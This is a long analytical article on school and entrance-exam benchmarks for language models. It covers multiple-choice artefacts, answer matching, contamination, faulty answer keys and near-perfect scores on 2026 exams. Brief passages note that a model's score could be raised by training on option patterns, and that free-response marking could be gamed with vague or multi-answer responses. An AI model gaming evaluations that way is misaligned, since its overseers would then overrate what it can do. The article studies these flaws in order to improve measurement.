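| Written answer, with diagram | 25% | 45% | 20% |

A benchmark that kept only multiple-choice questions without diagrams would lose the most at eighth grade, where half of the questions require a written answer and 70% include a diagram. It would keep almost as large a share at twelfth grade as at fourth grade. The share of questions that require a written answer but have no diagram clearly increases by twelfth grade, and these questions often require an explanation.

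The benchmark also leaves out laboratory work, which counts for about 40% of the overall eighth-grade result. The written exam counts for about 60%. If every exam question carried equal marks, the part that Aristo attempted would be worth only about 15% of a pupil's result.

In other subjects and countries, the share of an exam that a benchmark leaves out doesn't consistently rise or fall with education level. The Kangaroo contest uses more figures for younger children, and China's middle school Chinese exam had too much writing for C-Eval, unlike the high school one. France's Baccalauréat, taken at the end of school, relies on long essays instead of multiple choice, so almost none of it would fit into a benchmark like IndoMMLU.

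Counting the missing questions also understates how much of the exam is lost, because one essay can be worth as much as dozens of short questions. The essay may also best separate strong students from average ones. Without its essay, a twelfth-grade history exam still tests knowledge of twelfth-grade facts, but not whether a student can build an argument from them.

Koto and colleagues don't report how many questions with images the teachers skipped in each grade when compiling IndoMMLU. The teachers probably skipped questions with maps in geography and circuit diagrams in physics. If so, GPT-3.5's senior high scores are for a more verbal version of these subjects than the one Indonesian pupils study.

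### What happens when images return

*GAOKAO-MM* (Zong and Qiu, 2024) is a benchmark of questions with images from eight subjects in China's university entrance exam. It includes 12 types of images, such as maps, photographs and graphs of functions. All ten models tested scored below 50%. GPT-4-Vision did best with 48.1%, followed by Qwen-VL-Plus with 41.2% and Gemini-Pro-Vision with 35.1%.

These scores don't show how much of the difficulty came from the images, because the same questions can't be answered without them. *Kaleidoscope* (Salazar, Fernández Burda and colleagues, 2025) allows a rough comparison between questions with and without images. It contains 20,911 questions in 18 languages, taken from real exams ranging from high school tests to professional licensing exams, and about 55% of them require an image. GPT-4o scored 21.6 points lower on those than on the text-only questions.

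Scores also varied by type of image, from 81.5% on questions with photographs and 76.5% on those with tables to 62.9% on those with diagrams. A model can often name the object in a photograph and answer from memory, whereas a diagram of forces or an electrical circuit may contain information that appears nowhere else.

Part of GPT-4o's 21.6-point gap is probably due to subject rather than to how well it interprets images. The models did much better in the humanities and social sciences (83.7%) than in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (59.2%), and diagrams are more common in scientific subjects.

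The best models of 2026 read exam papers far better than this, as their near-perfect results on whole entrance exams show. A text-only benchmark couldn't have measured that improvement. *Kaleidoscope* includes the images that other benchmarks leave out, but it has only four-option multiple-choice questions, so it still omits essays and written working.

### Adding more options

The simplest way to make guessing harder is to add distractors. In 2019, Clark and colleagues gave each question eight options instead of four, picking extra ones that Aristo was likely to choose. Its scores fell by about ten points even after retraining, which suggests that it had learned most of the material but was weak on some of it.

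MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, has up to ten options per question, which lowers the chance score to 10%. Its builders removed questions that most models found easy and used GPT-4 Turbo to write additional distractors. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on samples from both benchmarks and found an average accuracy of 79% on MMLU and 63% on MMLU-Pro.

Part of this drop seems to come from faulty questions. The share of questions with implausible distractors rose from 7% to 17%, and the share with an option marked wrong that was actually right rose from 10% to 22%. One question asks how an element's atomic number changes when it emits certain particles. The correct answer is "zero", but one of the added distractors, "does not change", means the same thing, so a model that knows the physics can still be marked wrong.

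These percentages are estimates, because language models judged which questions were faulty. On benchmark questions that people had checked, one of the best of these models agreed with the human verdict 82% of the time, compared with 74% for calling every question faultless.

The extra distractors in MMLU-Pro may also give the answer away, because they and the original options have different authors. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to choose answers from the options alone. It scored 39% on MMLU and 41% on MMLU-Pro. After correction for guessing, the scores are 19% and 34%, so the ten-option MMLU-Pro contained more clues.

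Raman and colleagues found the opposite for most models without such training. Given only the answer options, these models usually beat chance by less on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, after adjustment for the number of options. The two findings are compatible because MMLU-Pro's options contain patterns that a model can learn to exploit, but most models don't use them without being trained to. A developer could therefore raise a model's score by training it on similar questions, without teaching it anything about the subjects.

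### Shuffling the options

Researchers can reduce the effect of option order by asking each question in several orders and taking the most common answer. When Hanna and Feng also told the model to reason first, this method gave the highest accuracy in seven of the eight model-benchmark pairs they tested. But it needs one run per option, so a ten-option question takes ten runs. It also hides uncertainty, because a model that is right in three orders out of four gets the same mark as one that is right in all four.

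Shuffling the answer options also spoils some questions. In Hanna and Feng's sample, 78 MMLU questions had an option such as "all of the above", which stops making sense if it moves to the top of the list. That option was correct in 41 of the 78, so always choosing it would work much better than guessing. Researchers need to rewrite or remove such questions before shuffling.

### Taking the options away

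The more radical remedy is to show the model only the question. Raman and colleagues tested 27 models with and without options on questions whose answers a program could check. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning.

Lucky guesses explain only a small part of this. OpenAI's o3, for example, scored 77.3% without options. Blind guessing among four options on the questions it missed would have raised that to about 83%. Nearly all the reasoning models scored above 90% with options.

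A model might also calculate a slightly wrong number and pick the closest option. This happened in about 23% of the cases where a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them. In the other cases, the options must have helped in another way, such as by letting the model test each one. Strict marking may also account for part of the gap, because the program marked an answer wrong if it included extra digits that were inaccurate.

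Most school subjects have answers that a program can't easily check. Chandak and colleagues recommend answer matching, in which a model answers the question in its own words and a second model checks whether the response means the same thing as a reference answer.

The first test used difficult mathematics problems for which a program could check whether each written answer was correct. The table shows how closely four ways of marking agreed with the program, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

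| Marking method | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| DeepSeek V3 without a reference answer | 0.72 |
| Small Qwen3 model with a reference answer | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 with a reference answer | 0.98 |

Having a reference answer mattered far more than the size of the model doing the marking. A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters marked more reliably with the reference answer than DeepSeek V3, with 671 billion, did without it. On questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, recent models with a reference answer agreed with human markers about as well as the humans agreed with each other.

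Answer matching, in which a second model checks a free-form answer against a reference answer, doesn't have to cost more than multiple choice. Models wrote longer responses when given options, often because they solved the problem first and then went through the list. The extra text cost at least as much as running the second model.

### How the rankings change

Chandak and colleagues found that removing the answer options changed the ranking of models, which means that options help some models more than others. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 27B and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek R1's answers fell considerably in the ranking. On GPQA-Diamond, WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout dropped. Several small commercial models, including GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, rose.

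The researchers suggest that commercial developers optimise their models for conversation, where users don't supply answer options. This is plausible but untested. Whatever the reason, a school that wants a model to explain chemistry to pupils could choose the wrong one if it looks only at multiple-choice scores.

Removing the answer options also makes old tests harder. On GPQA-Diamond, accuracy fell by more than 20 points across the 2025 models tested, and the best scored about 60%. The same change could give nearly saturated school benchmarks some further use.

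### The limits of free-response marking

Many exam questions are too vague without their answer options, or have more than one correct answer. When Chandak and colleagues removed such questions, they lost more than half of the set, and the remainder leaned towards science and mathematics. A school benchmark converted in this way might lose most of its civics and literature questions but keep its chemistry ones, which would change how scores vary by education level for reasons unrelated to the models.

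The question about melting iron would be hard to convert into a written-answer question because it has more than one correct answer. The reference answer would be that the particles move more rapidly, but a pupil who wrote that they can now slide past one another would also be right without matching it. IndoMMLU's question about diluted oxalic acid would convert well, because 0.80 M is the only correct answer.

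Answer matching is also open to cheating. A model could give a vague response or list several answers to raise the chance of a match. Chandak and colleagues didn't test this. They suggest reporting multiple-choice scores as well, so that a model with suspiciously good free-response results stands out.

Essays are even harder to mark, because no reference answer covers every good essay. Teachers can mark them, but teachers are expensive and disagree with one another. Language models are cheaper but tend to give marks that are too high, as GPT-4 Turbo did in the humanities part of GAOKAO-Bench. When Chandak and colleagues had leading models mark short answers without a reference answer, more than 80% of the models' errors were wrong answers marked as right.

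The standard for a good essay also depends on the school level. A clear page on the causes of a war might earn full marks in sixth grade and a poor mark in twelfth. The marker therefore needs criteria for each grade and sample essays by real pupils. Without them, a difference between a model's scores at two grade levels could come from the marker's idea of what a twelve-year-old should be able to write.

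Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber propose a compromise in which the model chooses an option and then justifies it. A program marks the choice, and a person or another model marks the explanation. This would expose a model that picked Article 17 by luck. The explanations would still be hard to mark, because models can write convincing ones for wrong answers.

### The case for repairing multiple choice

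Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber criticise multiple choice at length but don't want researchers to abandon it. Some real tasks consist of comparing given answers, and the format tests reading comprehension and factual knowledge reasonably well. Its scoring is also easy to reproduce, whereas human or model judgements of open answers vary and are easier to manipulate.

Exam questions are a good starting point for repairs. In an audit of 12 benchmarks, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues found far fewer writing faults in questions from student exams than in those written by crowdworkers or models. They also found that superficial clues are a smaller problem than options-only scores suggest. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, models could answer 83% of the questions from the options alone, but only 6% counted as flawed after the researchers excluded cases where the models had inferred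 the original question from the options.

Corrections to faulty questions also need checking. Removing questions with two or more writing faults moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from third place to first among ten models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from second to fourth. Having a model rewrite the faulty questions worked poorly. GPT-5.2 reduced the share of TruthfulQA questions with at least two faults from 97% to 64%, but introduced a new fault into 56% of them.

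Changing the procedure may be safer than rewriting the questions. Raman and colleagues found that multiple choice remained a good guide to how well models answer without options if the models did all their reasoning before they saw the options. A model would first answer the question in its own words and then pick the matching option without further reasoning. This is difficult with models that always reason before replying, because they can start reasoning again once the options appear.

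Another reason to keep the answer options in school exams is that the pupils had them too. If 60% of eighth-graders answered a four-option question correctly, a fair comparison requires giving the model the same four options. Removing the options would make the test better at showing what the model can produce, but the model's score could no longer be fairly compared with the pupils'.

A benchmark divided by school level could keep its original questions and add two quick checks at each level, one with the options in different orders and one with the options shown without the question. If a model scored 35% from the options alone at primary school level and 50% at university entrance level, its scores on the full questions would understate how much harder the entrance exams were for it. If the two figures were similar, the options would be less likely to explain any difference in scores between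 the levels.

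## Leaked questions, new exam papers and near-perfect scores

A model may also choose the right option because the question and its answer were in its training data. Exam benchmarks are especially prone to this contamination because their questions usually come from the public web, which also supplies much of the data used to train models. For example, the teachers who compiled IndoMMLU used only exams that already had an answer key online.

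### How leaks can distort scores by school level

After a well-known university entrance exam, newspapers and exam boards publish the paper, tutoring companies post worked solutions, and students discuss the hardest questions for years. A village school's term test may appear on one website or none. A model's training data therefore probably contains more of the entrance paper and repeats it more often.

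Evidence from programming and mathematics problems supports this. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT models' success on two problem collections, Codeforces and Project Euler, was related to both a problem's release date and its popularity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Popularity alone would be weak evidence of leakage, since people may copy easy problems more often, but the link with release date makes leakage a much more likely explanation.

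Suppose a model can work out 75% of primary school answers and 45% of university entrance answers. If it has also memorised 2% of the primary answers and 20% of the entrance answers, spread evenly over the questions it could and couldn't do, its scores are:

primary: 0.75 + 0.02 × 0.25 = 75.5%

entrance: 0.45 + 0.20 × 0.55 = 56%

The gap between the levels shrinks from 30 points to 19.5. If GPT-3.5's training data included more of IndoMMLU's entrance questions than of its primary school questions, the model's real decline was steeper than the published one. The distortion could go the other way, for example in a country where homework websites are full of primary school worksheets.

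### Keeping questions out of training data

To guard against leaked questions, Hou and colleagues built E-EVAL from regional homework, practice questions and mock exams instead of China's national exams, which circulate more widely. They preferred PDF and Word files to plain web text. They published the answers for small development and validation sets but not for the 3,812 test questions, so other researchers had to submit their models' answers to a website for marking.

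Choosing obscure questions is probably the most useful of these precautions. The PDF format offers little protection, because a developer can extract the text as easily as Hou and colleagues did with their own scripts. Keeping the benchmark's answer key private doesn't remove the original questions from the two public education websites where the researchers found them, and the answers may be there too.

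A safer source is an exam whose answers the exam board never released. *Bilingual Evaluation of Language Models on General Knowledge in University Entrance Exams* (2024) used such questions from UNED, Spain's distance-learning university, although this made its dataset smaller. Its researchers believe the contamination risk is limited, but they did not search the web for unofficial answers.

Developers can also look for exam questions in their own training data. For GPT-4, OpenAI removed spaces and symbols from each question, picked three random strings of 50 characters and searched the training data for them. A single match counted as contamination. This method misses slightly reworded questions, and it can flag a question whose text appeared without the answer. OpenAI found that contamination had very little effect on GPT-4's exam results overall, but it did not search the much smaller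 dataset it used for later training with human feedback.

### Comparing old and new questions

The most direct way to measure the effect is to write new questions that are as hard as the old ones. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They had people write 1,205 new problems, without help from language models, that matched GSM8K's in number of steps and size of answers.

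They then checked that the two sets were equally hard. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. When shown four old problems and one new one, people picked out the new one 22% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected from guessing. Two models trained before GSM8K existed also each did about equally well on both sets.

Some later models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems. An advantage of that size could raise a model's score from 61% to above IndoMMLU's pass mark. Phi and Mistral models of almost every size scored lower on the new problems, and models that were more likely to reproduce the old problems word for word tended to drop more.

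The leading models of 2024 showed little or no drop on the new problems. One explanation is that their developers filtered the training data more carefully, and another is that these models could solve the problems whether or not they had seen them. The researchers lean towards the second, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and it would be odd for a company to clean the data for only one of its models. Even the models that dropped could solve many of the new problems. Phi-2, for example, lost 6% but still solved more than half.

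*Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) compared results by year, using the English versions of Poland's final exams for doctors and dentists. If models depended on leaked answers, their scores should be lower on exams held after their training data ends. The study found no consistent drop, and scores on the 2025 exams were often close to the average for 2020 to 2024. Differences in difficulty from year to year could hide a small effect, but probably not a large one.

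But newer models do seem to remember public benchmarks. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026) hid one wrong option from each question and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to supply it exactly. All three succeeded far more often on existing benchmarks than on the researchers' newly generated questions.

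A model can sometimes guess a wrong option without having seen it. In IndoMMLU's question about diluted oxalic acid, anyone who forgets the dilution gets 0.08 M, so a model could predict that distractor from the chemistry alone. The test also doesn't measure how many marks a model gained by remembering questions. Islam and colleagues' results are good evidence that leaks remain common, while results on the new arithmetic problems suggest that strong models may gain little from them on easy material. Nobody seems to have made the same comparison at every school level, which would require new questions for each level.

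### Wrong answer keys

Some of the answers a model could memorise are wrong. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. They estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions are faulty.

| Fault | Share of MMLU questions (%) |
|---|---|
| Unclear question | 2.47 |
| More than one correct option | 1.54 |
| Wrong answer in the key | 1.42 |
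| No correct option | 0.62 |
| Unclear options | 0.44 |

The worst subject was virology, where 57 of the 100 questions were faulty and 33 had the wrong answer in the key. One question suggested preventing Ebola outbreaks by sending the American army to West Africa. In college chemistry, a program caused some of the faults by misreading questions that ran over several lines. It turned part of the question into option A and dropped option D.

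Even a model that makes no mistakes loses a mark whenever the answer key is wrong. If it also has to guess when no option is correct, and picks at random when two are, it loses about 2.7 points on MMLU in total. It may lose up to 2.9 more on the unclear questions. Its score would therefore be between about 94% and 97%, and a much higher score would suggest luck or memorised errors from the key.

Gema and colleagues found possible signs of such memorisation in professional law and formal logic, where some models matched the answer key at least as often on faulty questions as on sound ones. But most of the faulty questions in both subjects had more than one correct option, so a model could often match the key by choosing one of them. Questions with a plainly wrong key would be a better test, but the sample included only two in law and one in logic.

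Faulty questions can also distort comparisons of scores across education levels. The table groups the experts' results by the level in each MMLU subject's name and weights every subject equally. In elementary mathematics, the only elementary subject, 3% of questions were faulty.

| Level | Subjects | Faulty questions (%) | Without the worst subject (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 14 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
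| College | 6 | 5.8 | 2.0 |
| Professional | 4 | 7.3 | 3.7 |

A model marked wrong on every faulty question and right on all the others would score about 98% at high school level and 93% at professional level, even if it knew the material at both levels equally well. College chemistry, with 25 faulty questions out of 100, and professional law, with 18, cause most of this apparent decline.

Faulty questions can also change how models rank. Llama 3.1 405B scored 57% on all the virology questions and ranked 16th. On the questions without faults, it scored 93% and tied for first among the ten models that Gema and colleagues compared.

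Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked whether a strong model's last few errors come from mistakes in the answer key. They studied 15 older benchmarks that researchers had largely moved on from once models reached about 90% to 95%. They gave the questions to several leading models and read every one that at least one model got wrong. Some made no sense, such as a problem about cows that begins with ten stalls and ends with twenty.

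On most of the benchmarks, faulty questions accounted for more than half of the models' apparent errors. Even so, no model answered every question correctly on most of the corrected benchmarks. For example, one question described a person who stirred coffee with a pen and found that "it" got full of ink. Most of the models chose the pen instead of the coffee as the meaning of "it".

### Exams taken after a model's release

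A model can't have memorised an exam written after its training ended, so a new paper is a much more reliable test than an old one, provided the model can't search the web for solutions. This advantage holds only for models released before the paper. Next year's exam may be easier or harder, so researchers can't directly compare scores across years.

South Korea's university entrance exam suits this kind of test because its writers live in isolation for about 40 days beforehand. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on the 2026 Korean CSAT Mathematics Exam*, Pyeon, Heo and colleagues (2025) copied out all 46 mathematics questions and began testing 24 already available models within two hours of the questions' release in November 2025.

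Models in the GPT-5 family scored 100 out of 100, but only with some combinations of prompt language and input format, so a single attempt might have earned less. Grok 4, Qwen 3 235B and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above 97. The small open model gpt-oss-20B scored 95.7 for about one cent. Models were weakest in calculus and did better with typed questions than with images of them.

Pyeon and colleagues describe their test as completely free of contamination. The claim is convincing for the exact questions, but the models had probably seen many similar ones from earlier years. This doesn't make the comparison with students unfair, because students also practise on old papers. However, a high score on an unseen exam need not show that a model can solve unfamiliar kinds of problems.

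### Japan's exams in 2026

The Japanese company LifePrompt tested ChatGPT on the national Common Test in January 2026. ChatGPT answered 97% correctly across 15 subjects, with full marks in nine, according to Bernama's *ChatGPT Gets Full Marks In 9 Japan Unified University Entrance Exam Subjects* (2026). Its lowest score was 90%, in Japanese language.

The University of Tokyo's own exam requires longer answers. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Models Take University of Tokyo Exam... Surpass Top Human Scores* reports that LifePrompt worked with the education company Kawaijuku on this test. ChatGPT took it without web search and earned full marks in mathematics but did poorly on history essays, according to The Asia Business Daily's *ChatGPT Tops University of Tokyo Entrance Exam After Failing Two Years Ago*. Gizchina's *ChatGPT Just Outscored Every Human at Tokyo and Kyoto University Entrance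 Exams* reports that ChatGPT scored 25% on the world history essays and 90% in English.

Despite those essays, ChatGPT scored 452 of 550 points on the humanities exam, compared with the top successful candidate's 434, according to Tokyo Weekender. A student who saw only the total might trust ChatGPT to write a history essay, which was the task it did worst.

These figures come from an AI company, not the university. GPT-5.2 Thinking, the version of ChatGPT tested, came out before the exams, so it could not have trained on them.

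### The gaokao in June 2026

The Yangcheng Evening News (羊城晚报) tested eight Chinese and American models on China's gaokao and described the test in *广东高考放榜，大模型“高考全科”测评* (2026). It gave every model the same prompt and accepted only the first answer. Two experienced teachers marked the essays and worked solutions without knowing which model had written them.

Claude Opus 4.8 tied for first place in the physics track with Spark X2, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek. Each scored 708 of 750 points. In the history track, Spark X2 was the only model to reach 700, and Claude came fifth. Both tracks include Chinese, mathematics and English, so Claude's lower rank in the history track must come from the other three subjects.

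Marks for the Chinese essay ranged only from 53 to 57 out of 60. The best essay lost one point for length and two for an ordinary theme and a weak ending. In mathematics, Spark X2 lost two of the 17 marks on the final problem for using notation from university mathematics. That deduction has more to do with following the school syllabus than with solving the problem.

The newspaper did not have the official papers, so it compared several versions circulating online and warned that the result might differ from the real exam. It had no complete geography paper for Guangdong, the province whose exam it was using, and substituted the one from Shandong. It did not report whether the models could search the web, where people had probably posted solutions along with the questions. These weaknesses make small differences between models unreliable, but they probably don't explain most of a 708-point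 score.

A week earlier, the technology outlet 智东西's *从高考数学满分到AI辅助填志愿，国产大模型走到哪一步了？* (2026) had reported that Tencent's assistant Yuanbao scored full marks in mathematics and 142 out of 150 in Chinese. This evidence is weaker because the article reads like promotion, doesn't name the competing models and relies on questions that people wrote down from memory.

In one multiple-choice question about number sequences, Yuanbao tried the four options in turn instead of deriving the answer. In another, its reasoning had small gaps that did not affect the result. It lost no marks for either, so its perfect score doesn't mean that all its mathematics was flawless.

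### The Korean exam a year later

In November 2026, Jung gave three AI tools the English reading and mathematics sections of South Korea's new entrance exam. Claude Opus 5.5, a paid model, answered all 74 questions correctly. The free version of Perplexity got 71 right, and the free version of ChatGPT got all 28 English questions right but only 32 of the 46 in mathematics.

ChatGPT scored 70% on the mathematics paper, mainly because it marked 12 of its 46 answers as unconfirmed. It got 94% of the others right, with only two wrong. An exam would give no marks for the unconfirmed answers, but someone using ChatGPT to check homework might prefer them to wrong answers given without warning.

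Perplexity left two questions blank, one with a chart and one with the graph of a function, because it could not reliably read them from the PDF. Its only wrong answer was about the area of a triangle inside a hexagonal prism.

This was a reporter's test, not a controlled comparison. Jung does not say whether the tools could search the web, a particular concern for Perplexity, which is built around search. Perplexity's blank answers suggest it was not simply copying a published key. The test also left out English listening and every other subject.

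### Entrance exams are not equally hard

Exams that benchmarks class as university entrance level, such as Korea's mathematics paper and Indonesia's entrance exams, can differ greatly, even within one country. *Alvorada-Bench* has 4,515 multiple-choice questions from five Brazilian exams held between 1981 and 2025. The table shows the average accuracy of the 20 models tested in August 2025.

| Exam | Used for | Average accuracy (%) |
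|---|---|---|
| ENEM | National admissions | 86.2 |
| UNICAMP | University of Campinas | 86.1 |
| FUVEST | University of São Paulo | 82.1 |
| ITA | Aeronautical engineering school | 68.1 |
| IME | Military engineering school | 61.4 |

The gap of almost 25 points between ENEM and IME is larger than the 18 points GPT-4 lost between primary and high school in E-EVAL. Replacing ENEM questions with IME questions would make a benchmark's university entrance level look much harder without changing its label.

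Much of the gap is explained by subject, because the engineering schools test mainly mathematics and science, and the models averaged only 62.7% in mathematics over the whole benchmark. Leaks may also contribute, because millions of students take ENEM and many more websites are likely to discuss it than the engineering schools' exams. *Alvorada-Bench* treats all its scores as upper limits because questions may have leaked.

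The best models had already closed much of the gap in mathematics. OpenAI's o3 scored 93.8% in the subject and 94.6% overall, about the same as o3 Pro, the highest-scoring model. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small, cheap model, scored 60.5% overall.

### When nearly every answer is right

Claude's perfect score on the Korean exam is a clear case of the ceiling effect, because a full score is weak evidence of how often a model still makes mistakes. A model that misses 1% of such questions on average would get all 74 right almost half the time. A model that misses 2% would do so about 22% of the time, and one that misses 4% about 5% of the time. The second model makes twice as many mistakes as the first, but both could easily get a perfect score on one exam.

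Near-perfect scores also make it hard to compare a model's performance across education levels. If a model scores 98% at every school level, the levels may be equally easy for it, or the questions may be too easy to reveal a difference. Any remaining variation may come from wrong answer keys or unreadable answers. More questions would help, but someone would have to check them carefully, because an answer key with 3% errors can hide a model's own 1% error rate.

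Researchers can restore some of the differences between models' scores by limiting how much the models reason. Pyeon and colleagues found that raising GPT-5's reasoning setting increased its score from 82.6 to 100 but used four to five times as many tokens. Two models may therefore need very different amounts of computation to reach a perfect score.

### Where school levels still separate models

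School exams remain useful for comparing small models, such as those a school might run on its own computers. The 34-point range in *Alvorada-Bench* is wide enough to show differences between levels. Size alone is a poor guide to performance, though, since gpt-oss-20B did almost as well in Korean mathematics as models many times larger.

In languages with little training text, models also have room to improve at the lowest education levels, as small models' results on early reading in Kiswahili showed. Leaks are probably less of a problem in these languages because fewer exam papers are online, but fewer people check the answer keys.

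Questions that involve images or long written answers can reveal differences between even quite capable models. Perplexity's two blank answers were both to questions with a chart or graph, and in Tokyo ChatGPT did far worse on history essays than on mathematics. But essays can distinguish models only if better essays get higher marks. The four-point range in the gaokao essay scores could mean that the models wrote equally well, or that the marking scheme gave most competent essays a similar score.

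Questions from the easiest school levels can also test reliability. Vendrow and colleagues suggest looking for the hardest set of questions that a model can answer without a mistake. They arranged six mathematics benchmarks in order of difficulty, from one-step sums to high school problems, and removed or corrected faulty questions so that a score of 100% was possible. For a teacher using a model to mark fourth-grade arithmetic, reducing the error rate from one in a hundred to one in a thousand may matter more than a few extra points on an entrance exam.
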